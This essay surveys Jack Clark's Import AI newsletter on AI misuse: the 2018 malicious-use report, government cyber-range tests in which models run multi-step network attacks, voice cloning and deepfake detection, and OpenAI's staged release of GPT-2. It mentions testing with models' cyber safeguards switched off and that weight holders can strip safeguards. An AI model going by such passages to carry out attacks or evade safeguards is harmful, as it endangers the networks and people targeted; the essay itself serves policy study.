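# Import AI on AI misuse, synthetic media and the release of models

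## The newsletter and the 2018 warning about malicious uses of AI

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research that Jack Clark has written since 2016. Each issue contains several short items, each summarising a new paper or a piece of news. Most items end with a comment headed "Why this matters", or similar, in which Clark gives an opinion. Tech Tales, a short story, follows the last item. The format was still in use in 2026, when *Import AI 473* opened with a summary of a RAND paper on American strategy for superintelligence.

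Clark started as a journalist, covering distributed systems for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg, then became policy director of OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Clark describes the newsletter as an attempt to make a fast-moving field "legible" to many people.

Both companies have had to decide who gets their models, so Clark has often reported on this question while having a stake in it. A model's weights are the very large set of numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, modify it, and try to train away the restraints its developer put in. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the code and training data are public too. A developer can instead keep the weights and let customers send requests to its servers. This is called API (application programming interface) access, and it lets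 the developer watch for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic keeps its weights and earns its money from access, so an argument against releasing powerful weights also supports the way Clark's company does business. In 2018, though, when Clark first argued for less openness, OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with no model on sale.

### The report of February 2018

In February 2017 a workshop at the University of Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. A year later 26 people published the resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), on how to forecast, prevent and mitigate the deliberate harm people might do with AI. They came from research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, a Washington think tank, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), OpenAI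 and elsewhere. Clark's name is third in the list, which is ordered by contribution. He, Michael Page and Dario Amodei all worked at OpenAI, and the three wrote a summary for its website, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2018).

Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They looked only at technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years.

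The forecast's main argument is about cost, and it explains how existing threats could expand. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and its owner can copy it or run it on more computers. In spear phishing, for example, a fraudster studies one victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This works better than mass phishing but takes skilled labour, so attackers save it for valuable targets. If software does the research and the writing, more people can carry out these attacks, each of them can attack more often, and less valuable targets become worth the effort.

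Brundage and colleagues also expected new threats. Attackers might use AI to do things no person can, such as steering every drone in a swarm at once. Defenders who adopt AI would be exposed to its weaknesses; for example, changing a few pixels can fool an image classifier. They expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* sorts the threats by target. Digital security covers hacking and fraud. Physical security covers drones, weapons and vehicles. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked recordings. The report describes these political threats as most worrying in authoritarian states, but says democracies would suffer too.

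Short fictions illustrate the dangers. One, written as an official incident report, describes a cleaning robot that enters the underground car park of a German ministry at night. It is the same make as the ministry's own robots and follows two of them into the service lift. On the day of the attack it collects litter and sweeps corridors like the others until it recognises the finance minister, heads towards her and explodes. Investigators trace it to an office supply shop in Potsdam, where someone had paid cash, but can trace it no further. The attack requires face recognition, navigation and a product so common that buying one attracts no notice, but not a machine cleverer than a person.

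Brundage and colleagues relied on fictional scenarios partly because they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. Security researchers had built demonstrations, including a program that wrote tailored tweets to get people to click on a link. In 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, had staged a contest between automated hacking systems, and the winner then did badly against human experts. So Brundage and colleagues based their forecast on general properties of the technology and had almost no record of incidents to check it against. They reached no firm answer on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

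The 2018 paper makes four mild recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and should warn the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow methods from disciplines with more experience of handling misuse, such as computer security. A wider range of people should join the discussion.

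The bolder ideas appear further down, among topics for research, and concern openness. Laboratories might assess the risk of certain results before publishing them. There is a precedent in computer security, where people who find a serious flaw in a program often keep quiet about it until the maker has had a chance to fix it. A provider might also offer "central access" to a capability, so that customers use it as a service and never receive the technical details. API access later came to work in much the same way. Alternatively, trusted organisations might share sensitive findings only among themselves.

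Brundage and colleagues posed all of these as questions. They stressed how much research gains from openness and warned that misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for commercially motivated secrecy. Clark and Amodei later founded a company that sells central access to its models, so the warning applies to them as much as to anyone.

### Clark's shorter argument

Six days after OpenAI's summary, on 26 February 2018, Clark, in *Import AI #83*, put the case to the newsletter's readers under a mock alarm. It takes up a few paragraphs and is blunter than the report. Unpacked, it runs roughly like this:

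1. People misuse every powerful technology. An axe can fell trees or cut off heads, and a laboratory bench can turn out cures or poisons.
2. AI runs on generic hardware, so a misuser needs no special equipment.
3. Most of it sits in open-source software, so a misuser needs nobody's permission.
4. It improves through better algorithms and faster computers, and both kinds of progress happen in public.
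5. To make everything openly available is therefore acceptable for now, but probably won't be after a few more rounds of progress.
6. AI has so many uses that regulation to stop bad people from doing bad things with it is mostly "a non-starter".
7. The community therefore needs norms, standards on sharing information and new kinds of governance, and has limited time to work them out.

Clark was predicting that openness would go from acceptable to unacceptable, and he gave no threshold beyond "a few cranks more of Moore's Law" (the steady growth in the power of computer chips) and better algorithms. In the next item in the issue, he made a similar prediction about a voice-cloning system from the Chinese company Baidu, which was unconvincing at the time but would become a real problem some hardware generations later.

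Clark's word for a technology with this many uses is "omni-use". The older term, "dual-use", describes a technology with both civilian and military applications, or more broadly with both helpful and harmful ones. A government can control a dual-use good that has few uses and few buyers, such as a uranium centrifuge, by listing it, asking who wants one and licensing the sale. A system that writes code, answers chemistry questions and drafts letters has no comparably small set of uses and buyers to regulate. Brundage and colleagues kept the older term, but they called AI dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is. That is close to Clark's idea, so the new word mainly changes what a reader expects governments to be able to do.

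The argument has a gap here. If generic hardware and open software put AI beyond the reach of law, they should put it beyond the reach of norms too. A norm against publishing a dangerous result restrains only those who accept it, while a law also applies to people who disagree with it, so a single laboratory that rejects the norm can post the result for everybody. The number of possible uses is a problem for norms as well, because whoever reviews a paper before publication has to guess what strangers will do with it, and the guess gets harder as the uses multiply.

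One possible reply is that Clark was dismissing the regulation of uses, whereas a rule about release applies earlier, before the model is put to use. A developer who keeps the weights doesn't need to list every way a customer might misuse them. That seems right, but governments as well as professions can make rules about release, so the reply defends norms only by also accepting some regulation.

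Brundage and colleagues thought that limits on sharing code were unlikely to succeed fully, because not everyone would comply and well-resourced attackers could steal what they wanted. They still expected a mix of careful disclosure, better security and more awareness among policymakers to reduce the risk from less capable attackers. On this view, publication norms delay misuse, and their value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

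Clark's objection to law changed over the years. In *Import AI 410* (April 2025), Clark went through the options open to a policymaker who takes AI seriously: export controls, a government institute to study the technology, voluntary commitments from companies, and new legislation. Every option makes enemies, and Clark called legislation "extremely costly" but did not say that AI has too many uses for law to handle.

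The premise about generic hardware had also weakened by then. In the previous issue, number 409, Clark observed that much AI policy assumes that only a few organisations can gather enough computing power to train powerful models. If so, regulators know which organisations to deal with. Clark said the assumption might not hold for long, since startups had begun to train models across many scattered computers.

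### Misuse, accidents and structural risk

The report and issue 83 are both about people who mean harm. Much AI safety research is about accidents, in which a system does damage that its designers and users never intended. Brundage and colleagues left out accidents, mass unemployment and what they called system-level threats, such as a race in which competing developers skimp on safety though none of them is malicious.

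Early in 2019, *Import AI 134* gave readers a name for this neglected group: structural risk, meaning harm that arises because a technology reshapes the situation in which people act. Matthew van der Merwe used the term in a guest policy section, where he summarised an essay from the website Lawfare. Clark published the section with light edits, in the same issue as the news of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The example is the European railway system, which let states move large numbers of troops and weapons across the continent and may have helped to cause the First World War and widen it. The trains worked as designed, and moving an army was an ordinary use of them. Similarly, AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would make a first strike more tempting.

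This matters for the proposals on openness because a rule that keeps dangerous models inside a few companies would keep them from some would-be criminals but do nothing about a race between those companies or their governments. It could conceivably make the race worse by making it more valuable to be among the few with access. Van der Merwe called for different norms and institutions, ones that help rivals coordinate so that no country feels it must give up safety for performance in its military systems.

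### What later measurements add

By 2025 researchers could measure some of the abilities that had been guesswork in 2018. In issue 410 Clark reported on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge about viruses. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. Clark thought readers should be "sweating nervously", and headed the comment "everything machines for dual-use", which restates the omni-use idea.

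Biology is not one of the three domains of the 2018 report, which tends to support Clark's point that when a general system improves, its harmful abilities, including ones nobody had listed, improve along with the useful ones. It is harder to say how much danger the score represents. A model that answers well can give good advice, but the test doesn't show that a beginner could act on it. The researchers who built the test thought a chatbot that only gives advice was less risky than a system that can carry out tasks alone.

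Hacking is closer to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind, and models' measured performance at it improved very fast. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. In *Import AI 450* (March 2026), Clark (2026) reported its results on a corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. With the same allowance of computation, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, equivalent to about six of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack.

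Clark commented that this would "lower the cost of conducting cyberattacks and multiply the number of actors" able to carry them out, which repeats the 2018 prediction about the expansion of existing threats almost word for word. The product in question came from Clark's own company, though the measurements came from AISI.

Two weeks later, in *Import AI 452*, Clark (2026) covered a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, that rates hacking tasks by how long they take a human professional. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a little over three hours, and the task length at which models succeed half the time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Clark again commented that AI is an "everything machine", and that a system good at finding flaws for defenders is easy to use for attacks.

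The same study gives a rough idea of how long a norm might act as a delay. The most recent open-weight model in the study trailed the best closed ones by 5.7 months. One model is weak evidence for a general lag, but if the figure is roughly right, keeping the weights of a strong hacking model private gives defenders about half a year.

In issue 450 Clark had also written that models could not yet run an entire attack unattended. That stopped being true within weeks, when AISI reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers the hardest of them, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's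 GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median success cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

The five-year period that Brundage and colleagues had set themselves ended in early 2023, well before any of this. They had written that automated hacking tools might eventually outperform people, "though perhaps not for some time". They were right about the direction and can hardly be faulted on the timing, though they had been vague about it.

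*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several limits of the Zero Energy result. No people or AI systems responded to the intrusion as it happened. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on its own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Without that measurement, the count of successful runs on a test network provides little evidence about the 2018 forecast, which concerned how many people could carry out attacks, how often, and against whom.

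AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't reflect what a member of the public gets through OpenAI's servers. That is less reassuring if other people have the weights, because anyone with a copy can try to remove the safeguards. A test without them is probably the best available indication of what a stolen or freely downloadable model of this strength could do.

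## Synthetic media and trust in recordings

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text generated or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The 2018 report listed faked recordings among its political threats, and Clark has often written about them since, especially voice cloning, the imitation of a particular person's voice.

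### Voice cloning from 2017 to 2024

In *Import AI Newsletter 40* (2017), Clark described Lyrebird, a startup from the University of Montreal that said it could convincingly imitate anyone's voice from as little as a minute of audio. Its demonstrations included speeches in synthetic versions of Obama's, Clinton's and Trump's voices. Clark suggested adding generated video to turn any politician into a "meat puppet".

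Clark was less impressed by Baidu's system in issue 83, the following February. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tried two methods. Speaker adaptation takes a model that can already speak in many voices and trains it a little further on recordings of the new speaker. Speaker encoding uses a second model to turn the recordings into numbers that describe the voice, which the speaking model then uses. Speaker encoding needs less time and memory but sounds slightly less natural. The paper reported good performance from only a few samples, but Clark thought the best versions needed a hundred samples and still sounded like "a troll speaking from the bottom of a well".

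He still expected a much better version to destroy trust in recorded voices. An attacker would record someone through a compromised device, then use a model to generate entirely new speech in that person's voice. Ordinary people, as well as intelligence agencies, would have to worry about this.

By June 2024 the hundred samples had shrunk to three seconds of audio. Clark, in *Import AI 377*, reported that Microsoft's VALL-E 2 had brought voice cloning to human level. It works roughly like this:

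1. A codec, a program that compresses sound, turns a recording into a sequence of codes. Each short slice of sound gets eight of them.
2. During training, the model receives many recordings with their transcripts and learns to predict the codes from the text and from the codes that came before. One network predicts the first code of each slice, and another fills in the remaining seven.
3. To clone a voice, the user supplies a short recording, its transcript and a new sentence. The model treats the recording as the beginning of a sequence and continues it, so the new sentence comes out in the same voice.
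4. A decoder turns the predicted codes back into sound.

This is how a language model continues a paragraph in the style of its opening. The model needs no further training on the new speaker, unlike Baidu's speaker adaptation. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) refines an earlier version by changing how the system picks the next code when codes start to repeat, which keeps it from getting stuck in a loop, and by handling codes in groups, which makes it faster.

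Chen and colleagues claimed "human parity" only for two standard collections of recorded speech, on which the synthetic voices scored better than genuine recordings for word accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. They warned that quality depends on the length of the sample and on background noise.

Later assessments are less guarded. The deepfake researcher Siwei Lyu wrote in an article published by the University at Buffalo (2026) that voice cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold", and that a few seconds of audio were enough to copy a voice's rhythm, emotion and breathing. Hany Farid, who studies what people can perceive, told the radio station WBUR (2025) that listeners can no longer reliably tell real voices from synthetic ones, and that the same would soon be true of video. Clark's 2018 forecast about the technology has therefore come true, but it is harder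 to establish whether trust has collapsed too.

### Reality collapse and its two harms

Clark calls the wider danger "reality collapse". Clark (2022) used the term in *Import AI 304*, in an item on Make-A-Video, a Facebook system that generates short videos from written descriptions. He expected everyone to be able to generate text, video and music to their own taste, and so to live in a fantasy as specific as they liked, which would weaken "any sense of a shared reality". This could happen without deception. In issue 377, Clark extended the term to cloned voices and to a world full of synthetic media generally.

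Synthetic media can undermine a shared reality in two ways. People may believe fake recordings, or they may stop believing genuine ones. The second harm helps anyone embarrassed by a genuine recording, because they can call it a deepfake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". Reducing one harm can worsen the other. A campaign that teaches people to distrust what they hear will protect some of them from fraud, but it will also make genuine recordings easier to dismiss.

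Most of the evidence of harm concerns people believing fakes. According to the University at Buffalo article, some major retailers report more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day, a figure that counts calls whether or not they succeeded. The Neuron, an AI newsletter, relayed a Washington Post report that in June 2025 someone used a clone of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impersonator needed 15 to 20 seconds of public audio. Contacting the five officials does not mean the impersonator fooled them. In an earlier case, a British energy company lost $243,000 in 2019 after its chief executive took a call from a fake boss. A year before that, Clark had thought real problems were still "a few more compute turns" away.

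These were attempts to get someone to act on a message before checking it, and the target can defeat many of them by calling back on a known number. They are weak evidence of whether people still accept a recording as proof of what a politician said. Clark's example of that problem was Gabon, where suspicion of a video released by the government became linked to an attempted coup. The case is serious, but one crisis can't show how often people reject genuine footage.

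### What Clark asked Congress for

Clark gave the Gabon example when he testified on behalf of OpenAI at the House Intelligence Committee's hearing on deepfakes on 13 June 2019. Clark (2019) wrote in *Import AI 151* that he had collected about 25 responses from the AI community through a public form to help him prepare.

Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, argued that the public would have to treat digital media as "by-default untrustworthy" unless it came with a sign of authenticity from a trustworthy source. This default would protect people from fakes by making them doubt unverified genuine recordings too, which is close to the second harm. It is tolerable only if genuine recordings can carry proof of authenticity, so his proposals for supplying that proof mattered a good deal.

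He wanted social media platforms to confirm when a clip had come unaltered from a phone's sensors, and to prominently mark content of unknown origin. Editing software could log changes to an image or video. Platforms and news organisations could also share large generators and detectors with each other.

He asked the government for steady research funding, public education, competitions to build tools against fakes, and above all, measurement. He told the committee that nobody could say how good the generators were or how well detectors worked against them, and that officials needed shared standards to find out. He added that large-scale regulation might become necessary later.

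None of this would have restricted what OpenAI could build or release. Clark's reason was again that the techniques behind deepfakes are omni-use. They also serve medicine, translation and science, so controls aimed at one kind of output could stifle the others. While preparing, he had also found free deepfake tools online, some of which ran in a web browser, and a limit on one laboratory would have left those tools available.

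He pointed out that some useful controls have nothing to do with AI. Making it harder for criminals to fake the number they call from would hinder voice scams, however good the voice is. That still seems sensible for ordinary telephone fraud, though it would do little about the Rubio impersonator, who used the messaging app Signal.

### Detectors against generators

Clark had doubted for some months that detectors could keep a lasting advantage when he asked Congress to fund research into the question. In issue 134, in February 2019, he reported that Google had made a dataset of thousands of phrases in 68 synthetic voices. Google gave it to entrants in ASVspoof 2019, a contest to detect fake speech that might fool voice-identification systems. He liked that a developer was preparing for the misuse of its own technology, but was unsure that training ever better detectors against ever better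 generators "has an end-state that is stable".

The worry in the testimony is that a better detector can help developers train a better generator, because they often train generators to make output that another AI system classifies as real.

Later in 2019, *Import AI 170* covered a similar contest for video, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, organised by Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Partnership on AI. Facebook's "AI Red Team" (a red team looks for weaknesses by playing the attacker) released about 5,000 original and manipulated videos of actors who had consented. Because forgers could use the same videos to practise evading detectors, researchers had to register for access. Clark thought such small hurdles could greatly reduce bad behaviour, but offered no evidence.

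In the audio contest, a detector gives each recording a score, and whoever runs it chooses a cutoff above which a recording counts as fake. Raising the cutoff means the detector rejects fewer genuine recordings but lets more fakes through. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cutoff where both mistakes are equally common. Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, reported an equal error rate of 0.22% for the best entry against synthetic and converted speech, or about one mistake in 450 on fakes and the same on genuine speech. Human listeners could not tell some of these fakes from real speech, according to the paper on the contest's database, *ASVspoof 2019* (2019).

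The winning team's error rate was 0.22%, compared with 1.86% for the runner-up, and very few of the 48 teams got below 5%. The winner combined several detectors, and its best single detector was substantially weaker. Even at 0.22%, a large platform would get about 2,200 false alarms for every million genuine clips it checked.

The test was hard in that 11 of its 13 methods of faking speech were absent from the training data. But all the methods came from the same period, and the genuine speech came from one collection recorded under identical conditions. A later analysis, *ASVspoof 2019* (2021), concluded that detection had roughly kept pace with synthesis but might get worse with real-world noise. One of the hardest fakes to detect came from a generator with a component borrowed from speaker recognition. Todisco and colleagues inferred that progress in recognising voices also helps people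 fake them, a hint of the dynamic Clark feared.

In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) at the Alan Turing Institute in London tested how well a detector works on deepfake videos as the tools that generate them change. Their detector examines individual frames for traces of forgery, then examines how the frames follow one another. They trained one copy on an older set of real and fake webcam videos and another on a set whose fakes came from tools about six months newer, then tested each copy on both sets.

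They used two measures that are easy to confuse. Recall on fakes is the share of fakes that the detector catches at a given cutoff. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video, and it doesn't depend on a cutoff. Guessing scores 50% on AUROC, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

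| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Fakes caught | Genuine videos passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older set | Older set | 99.7% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Newer set | Newer set | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Older set | Newer set | 90.2% | 64.2% | 95.8% |
| Newer set | Older set | 94.5% | 97.8% | 75.8% |

The older detector missed more than a third of the newer fakes. Its AUROC fell less steeply than its recall, which suggests that it still rated most of the fakes as somewhat suspicious and that a different cutoff would have caught more of them but also produced more false alarms.

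The last row shows that the newer detector rejected almost a quarter of the genuine videos in the older set. Better generators can't explain those mistakes, because the videos were real. Some of the decay must come from other differences between the two sets, which contain different people, so the drop of over 30% probably doesn't measure only six months of progress in generators. False alarms like these also add to the second harm by giving people a technical reason to reject real recordings.

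These results partly support Clark's doubt. A detector loses its advantage over time, but a new one trained on recent fakes does very well again, so defenders have so far had to keep collecting fresh data but have not lost the ability to detect fakes. Richings and colleagues found that the best results required videos of at least 100 different people. They also assumed that fakes will keep containing traces a machine can learn, and admitted that this may change. Society would then have to rely on watermarks and records of where a file came from, much as Clark proposed in 2019. Watermarks work only if nearly every developer uses them, and attackers can try to remove or imitate them.

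### Whether showing is enough to spread a capability

Microsoft had no plans to release VALL-E 2. Chen and colleagues called it "purely a research project" and mentioned the risk of people using it to impersonate someone or fool a voice-identification system. In issue 377, Clark doubted that withholding the model would hold the technique back for long. He wrote that a technology sometimes spreads less through distributing the original research than through "just showing that something can be done".

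The capability did spread. Platformer's *What I learned while cloning my own voice* describes an "instant voice clone" that the startup ElevenLabs makes from barely a minute of audio. The Neuron reported that by 2026 the developer Kyutai had released Pocket TTS, which clones a voice from five seconds of audio and is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

Clark predicted this outcome, but it doesn't confirm his explanation, because Microsoft had published far more than a demonstration. The VALL-E 2 paper describes the design and training method, which a capable team could follow, and the system uses a publicly available codec. Chen and colleagues credited the first VALL-E, from 2023, with inspiring a series of later systems, and its method was public too. ElevenLabs dates from 2022, so it may not have drawn on Microsoft's work at all. A proper test of Clark's claim would need a laboratory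 to demonstrate a result, keep the method secret and see how long rivals took to match it.

The case suggests that withholding a model while publishing its method delays others only until they can rebuild it. The delay has some value, because most fraudsters can't build a speech model and have to wait for someone to sell or give them one. To gain much more time, a laboratory would have to withhold the paper as well. If Clark is right that a demonstration is enough, even withholding the paper would achieve little, and the important choice is whether to announce the result at all. Clark would then bear a little of the responsibility himself, since issue 377 of his newsletter reported both the result and the two refinements behind it.

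Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to keep their detectors current, because they need examples from the newest generators. A laboratory can reduce this problem by releasing recordings but not the model that made them, as Google did for the contest in 2019.

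## Publication norms and the staged release of GPT-2

Publication norms are researchers' shared expectations about which papers, code, data and models to release, when and to whom. AI researchers are usually expected to release nearly everything. As Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, the best description of a model is the model itself, so sharing it lets other scientists check the claims about it. But anyone who downloads the model can also put it to use. Researchers who publish at a conference can ask for a citation, but they have no say in what others do with the work.

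Clark presented this conflict in *Import AI 137* (2019) through a blog post by John Langford of Microsoft Research. Researchers were arguing about whether papers should always come with code or data so that others could reproduce the results. Some, including Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, thought authors should sometimes be free to publish a result without the details that would help people abuse it. Langford called reproducibility "a value but not an absolute value" and wanted conferences to encourage authors to submit code, but not require it. He thought AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, was worth publishing even if others could not easily reproduce it.

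Go programs aren't generally considered dangerous, so the example doesn't help much with deciding which results are dangerous, or who should decide. Clark called balancing reproducibility against potential harm one of the main challenges of AI research. He didn't mention in the item that he had taken part in a prominent attempt to strike that balance a few weeks earlier.

### Four models in nine months

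OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could often continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which lists Clark among its authors, said the laboratory would publish a paper and a much smaller model but withhold the full GPT-2 model, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. Axios wrote in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) that it knew of no earlier case in which a major research organisation had kept AI work secret for safety reasons. The 2018 report had raised the idea of assessing risks before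 publication, and OpenAI was now trying it.

Readers of the newsletter learned very little about this. In issue 134, Clark repeated the announcement's summary of what GPT-2 could do and mentioned a "robust discussion" about larger models and publication norms. He added that several days in a Twitter argument had made him more sympathetic to people who find heavy use of the site bad for their mental health. He did not say in the item that OpenAI had withheld the full model, so readers had to follow the link to find out what the argument was about.

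In its February announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, with the second model.

| 2019 | Parameters | Also released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first announced as 117 million) | Paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million (first announced as 345 million) | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
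| August | 774 million | Report on the release, template for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector, updated report |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners at four research institutions studied during the staged release. Partners with a copy of the model had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

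Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their first study, a person picked the most readable outputs. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group judged these stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

In the second study, no human edited the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

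Kreps and McCain gave no score for a human-written story in the second study, so it is hard to tell how good 6.91 is. The readers' comments are more informative. Many couldn't follow the logic, and one complained of a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two nuclear wars, but none said they thought a machine had written the text.

OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest model, in a test where people had written half the samples. OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. Suppose one post in a hundred is synthetic and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both synthetic and genuine posts. Out of a million posts, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 49,500 genuine posts, so more than four in five of the posts it flagged would be genuine. Accuracy was lower on short texts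 and passed 90% only at around 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts.

A forger could also fine-tune GPT-2, which means training it a little further on chosen text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute did this with the writings of four extremist ideologies and got fairly consistent propaganda for each. An existing detector missed most of it but almost never flagged human writing. Investigators could therefore suspect an account even if the detector flagged only one or two percent of its posts.

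OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no working code, and the participants showed little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage and noted that it had declined by mid-May. They knew that several governments had experimented with language models, but admitted that they could not easily observe states or sophisticated criminals, so their reassuring findings cover only the least capable attackers.

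OpenAI cited the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the largest model in November. This reasoning shows a weakness of staged release, because if a developer compares each model only with the last one it released, small steps can add up to a release it would have refused to make all at once. That probably did no harm with GPT-2, since other groups had already released larger models by November. OpenAI also said it was finishing the sequence to provide a test case of the full process.

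### The argument in 2019

Many specialists disliked the decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model before it published the research. VentureBeat reported a more substantial objection from Anima Anandkumar, director of machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia. She argued that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious people, who could reproduce it from the published ideas.

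Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, estimated the costs behind this objection in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He assumed that GPT-2 needed about ten times the computation of its predecessor, which had trained for a month on eight graphics processors. Ten rented servers could then train such a model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily pay that, but a small organisation hoping to study or counter such a campaign might not be able to.

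Howard still saw value in a delay, and didn't want AI researchers to abandon the computer security custom of withholding the details of a flaw while people prepare. But he thought the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to give many people the same tools. He ended by saying he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

The comparison with computer security may favour openness too much. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. One reason to think so is that a software maker can fix a flaw with an update, but there is no similar way to correct readers who believe a false story.

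The online magazine The Gradient published an essay on each side of the debate. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang (2019) distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but knowing that people can edit photographs makes an edited photograph less convincing. Zhang therefore wanted as many people as possible to see what GPT-2 could do. Zhang also doubted that the model was ready for misuse, noting that OpenAI's showcase story about unicorns gave them one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

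Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that text is different from photographs because people exchange most of their information in words. His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of public support. GPT-2could produce endless, differently worded comments in favour of any cause, and short comments don't need to be consistent over a page. Knowing that this happens doesn't help a reader pick out the real people in a forum. This seems a good answer to Zhang, whose defence works best when people can safely ignore whatever they doubt.

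Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less in practice than the titles of their articles suggest. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. Zelikman expected someone to reproduce the model within months whatever OpenAI did, and valued the decision to withhold it largely as practice on a case where mistakes would do little harm.

Clark defended it in similar terms, telling MIT Technology Review that AI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, which had staged the release of its own model, Grover, praised the intention but questioned "all the fanfare". Some policy researchers were more favorable. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), a commentary published in Lawfare and on the website of CNAS, a Washington think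 tank, credited OpenAI with starting a public debate by saying what it was withholding and why. It also asked future researchers to consider more than deliberate misuse and bias.

### Clark's verdict in 2024

Clark returned to the episode in *Import AI 375* (2024), five years after the release. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better models released much later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He gave no figures for the effects. He thought the most disruptive use so far was low-grade content that people generate to make money. He said OpenAI had not predicted this use, though it is similar to the spam on the list.

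Clark blamed the bad timing partly on imagining the wrong attacker. OpenAI had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the model, but few organisations have that much skill. Misuse became common when people without the skill got simple interfaces such as ChatGPT. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that an easy interface could let unskilled people misuse language models, though they couldn't say when. This is awkward for companies that defend API access as the cautious choice, because they can watch for abuse but also built some of the interfaces that made it easy. Clark named Anthropic's Claude as one of those interfaces.

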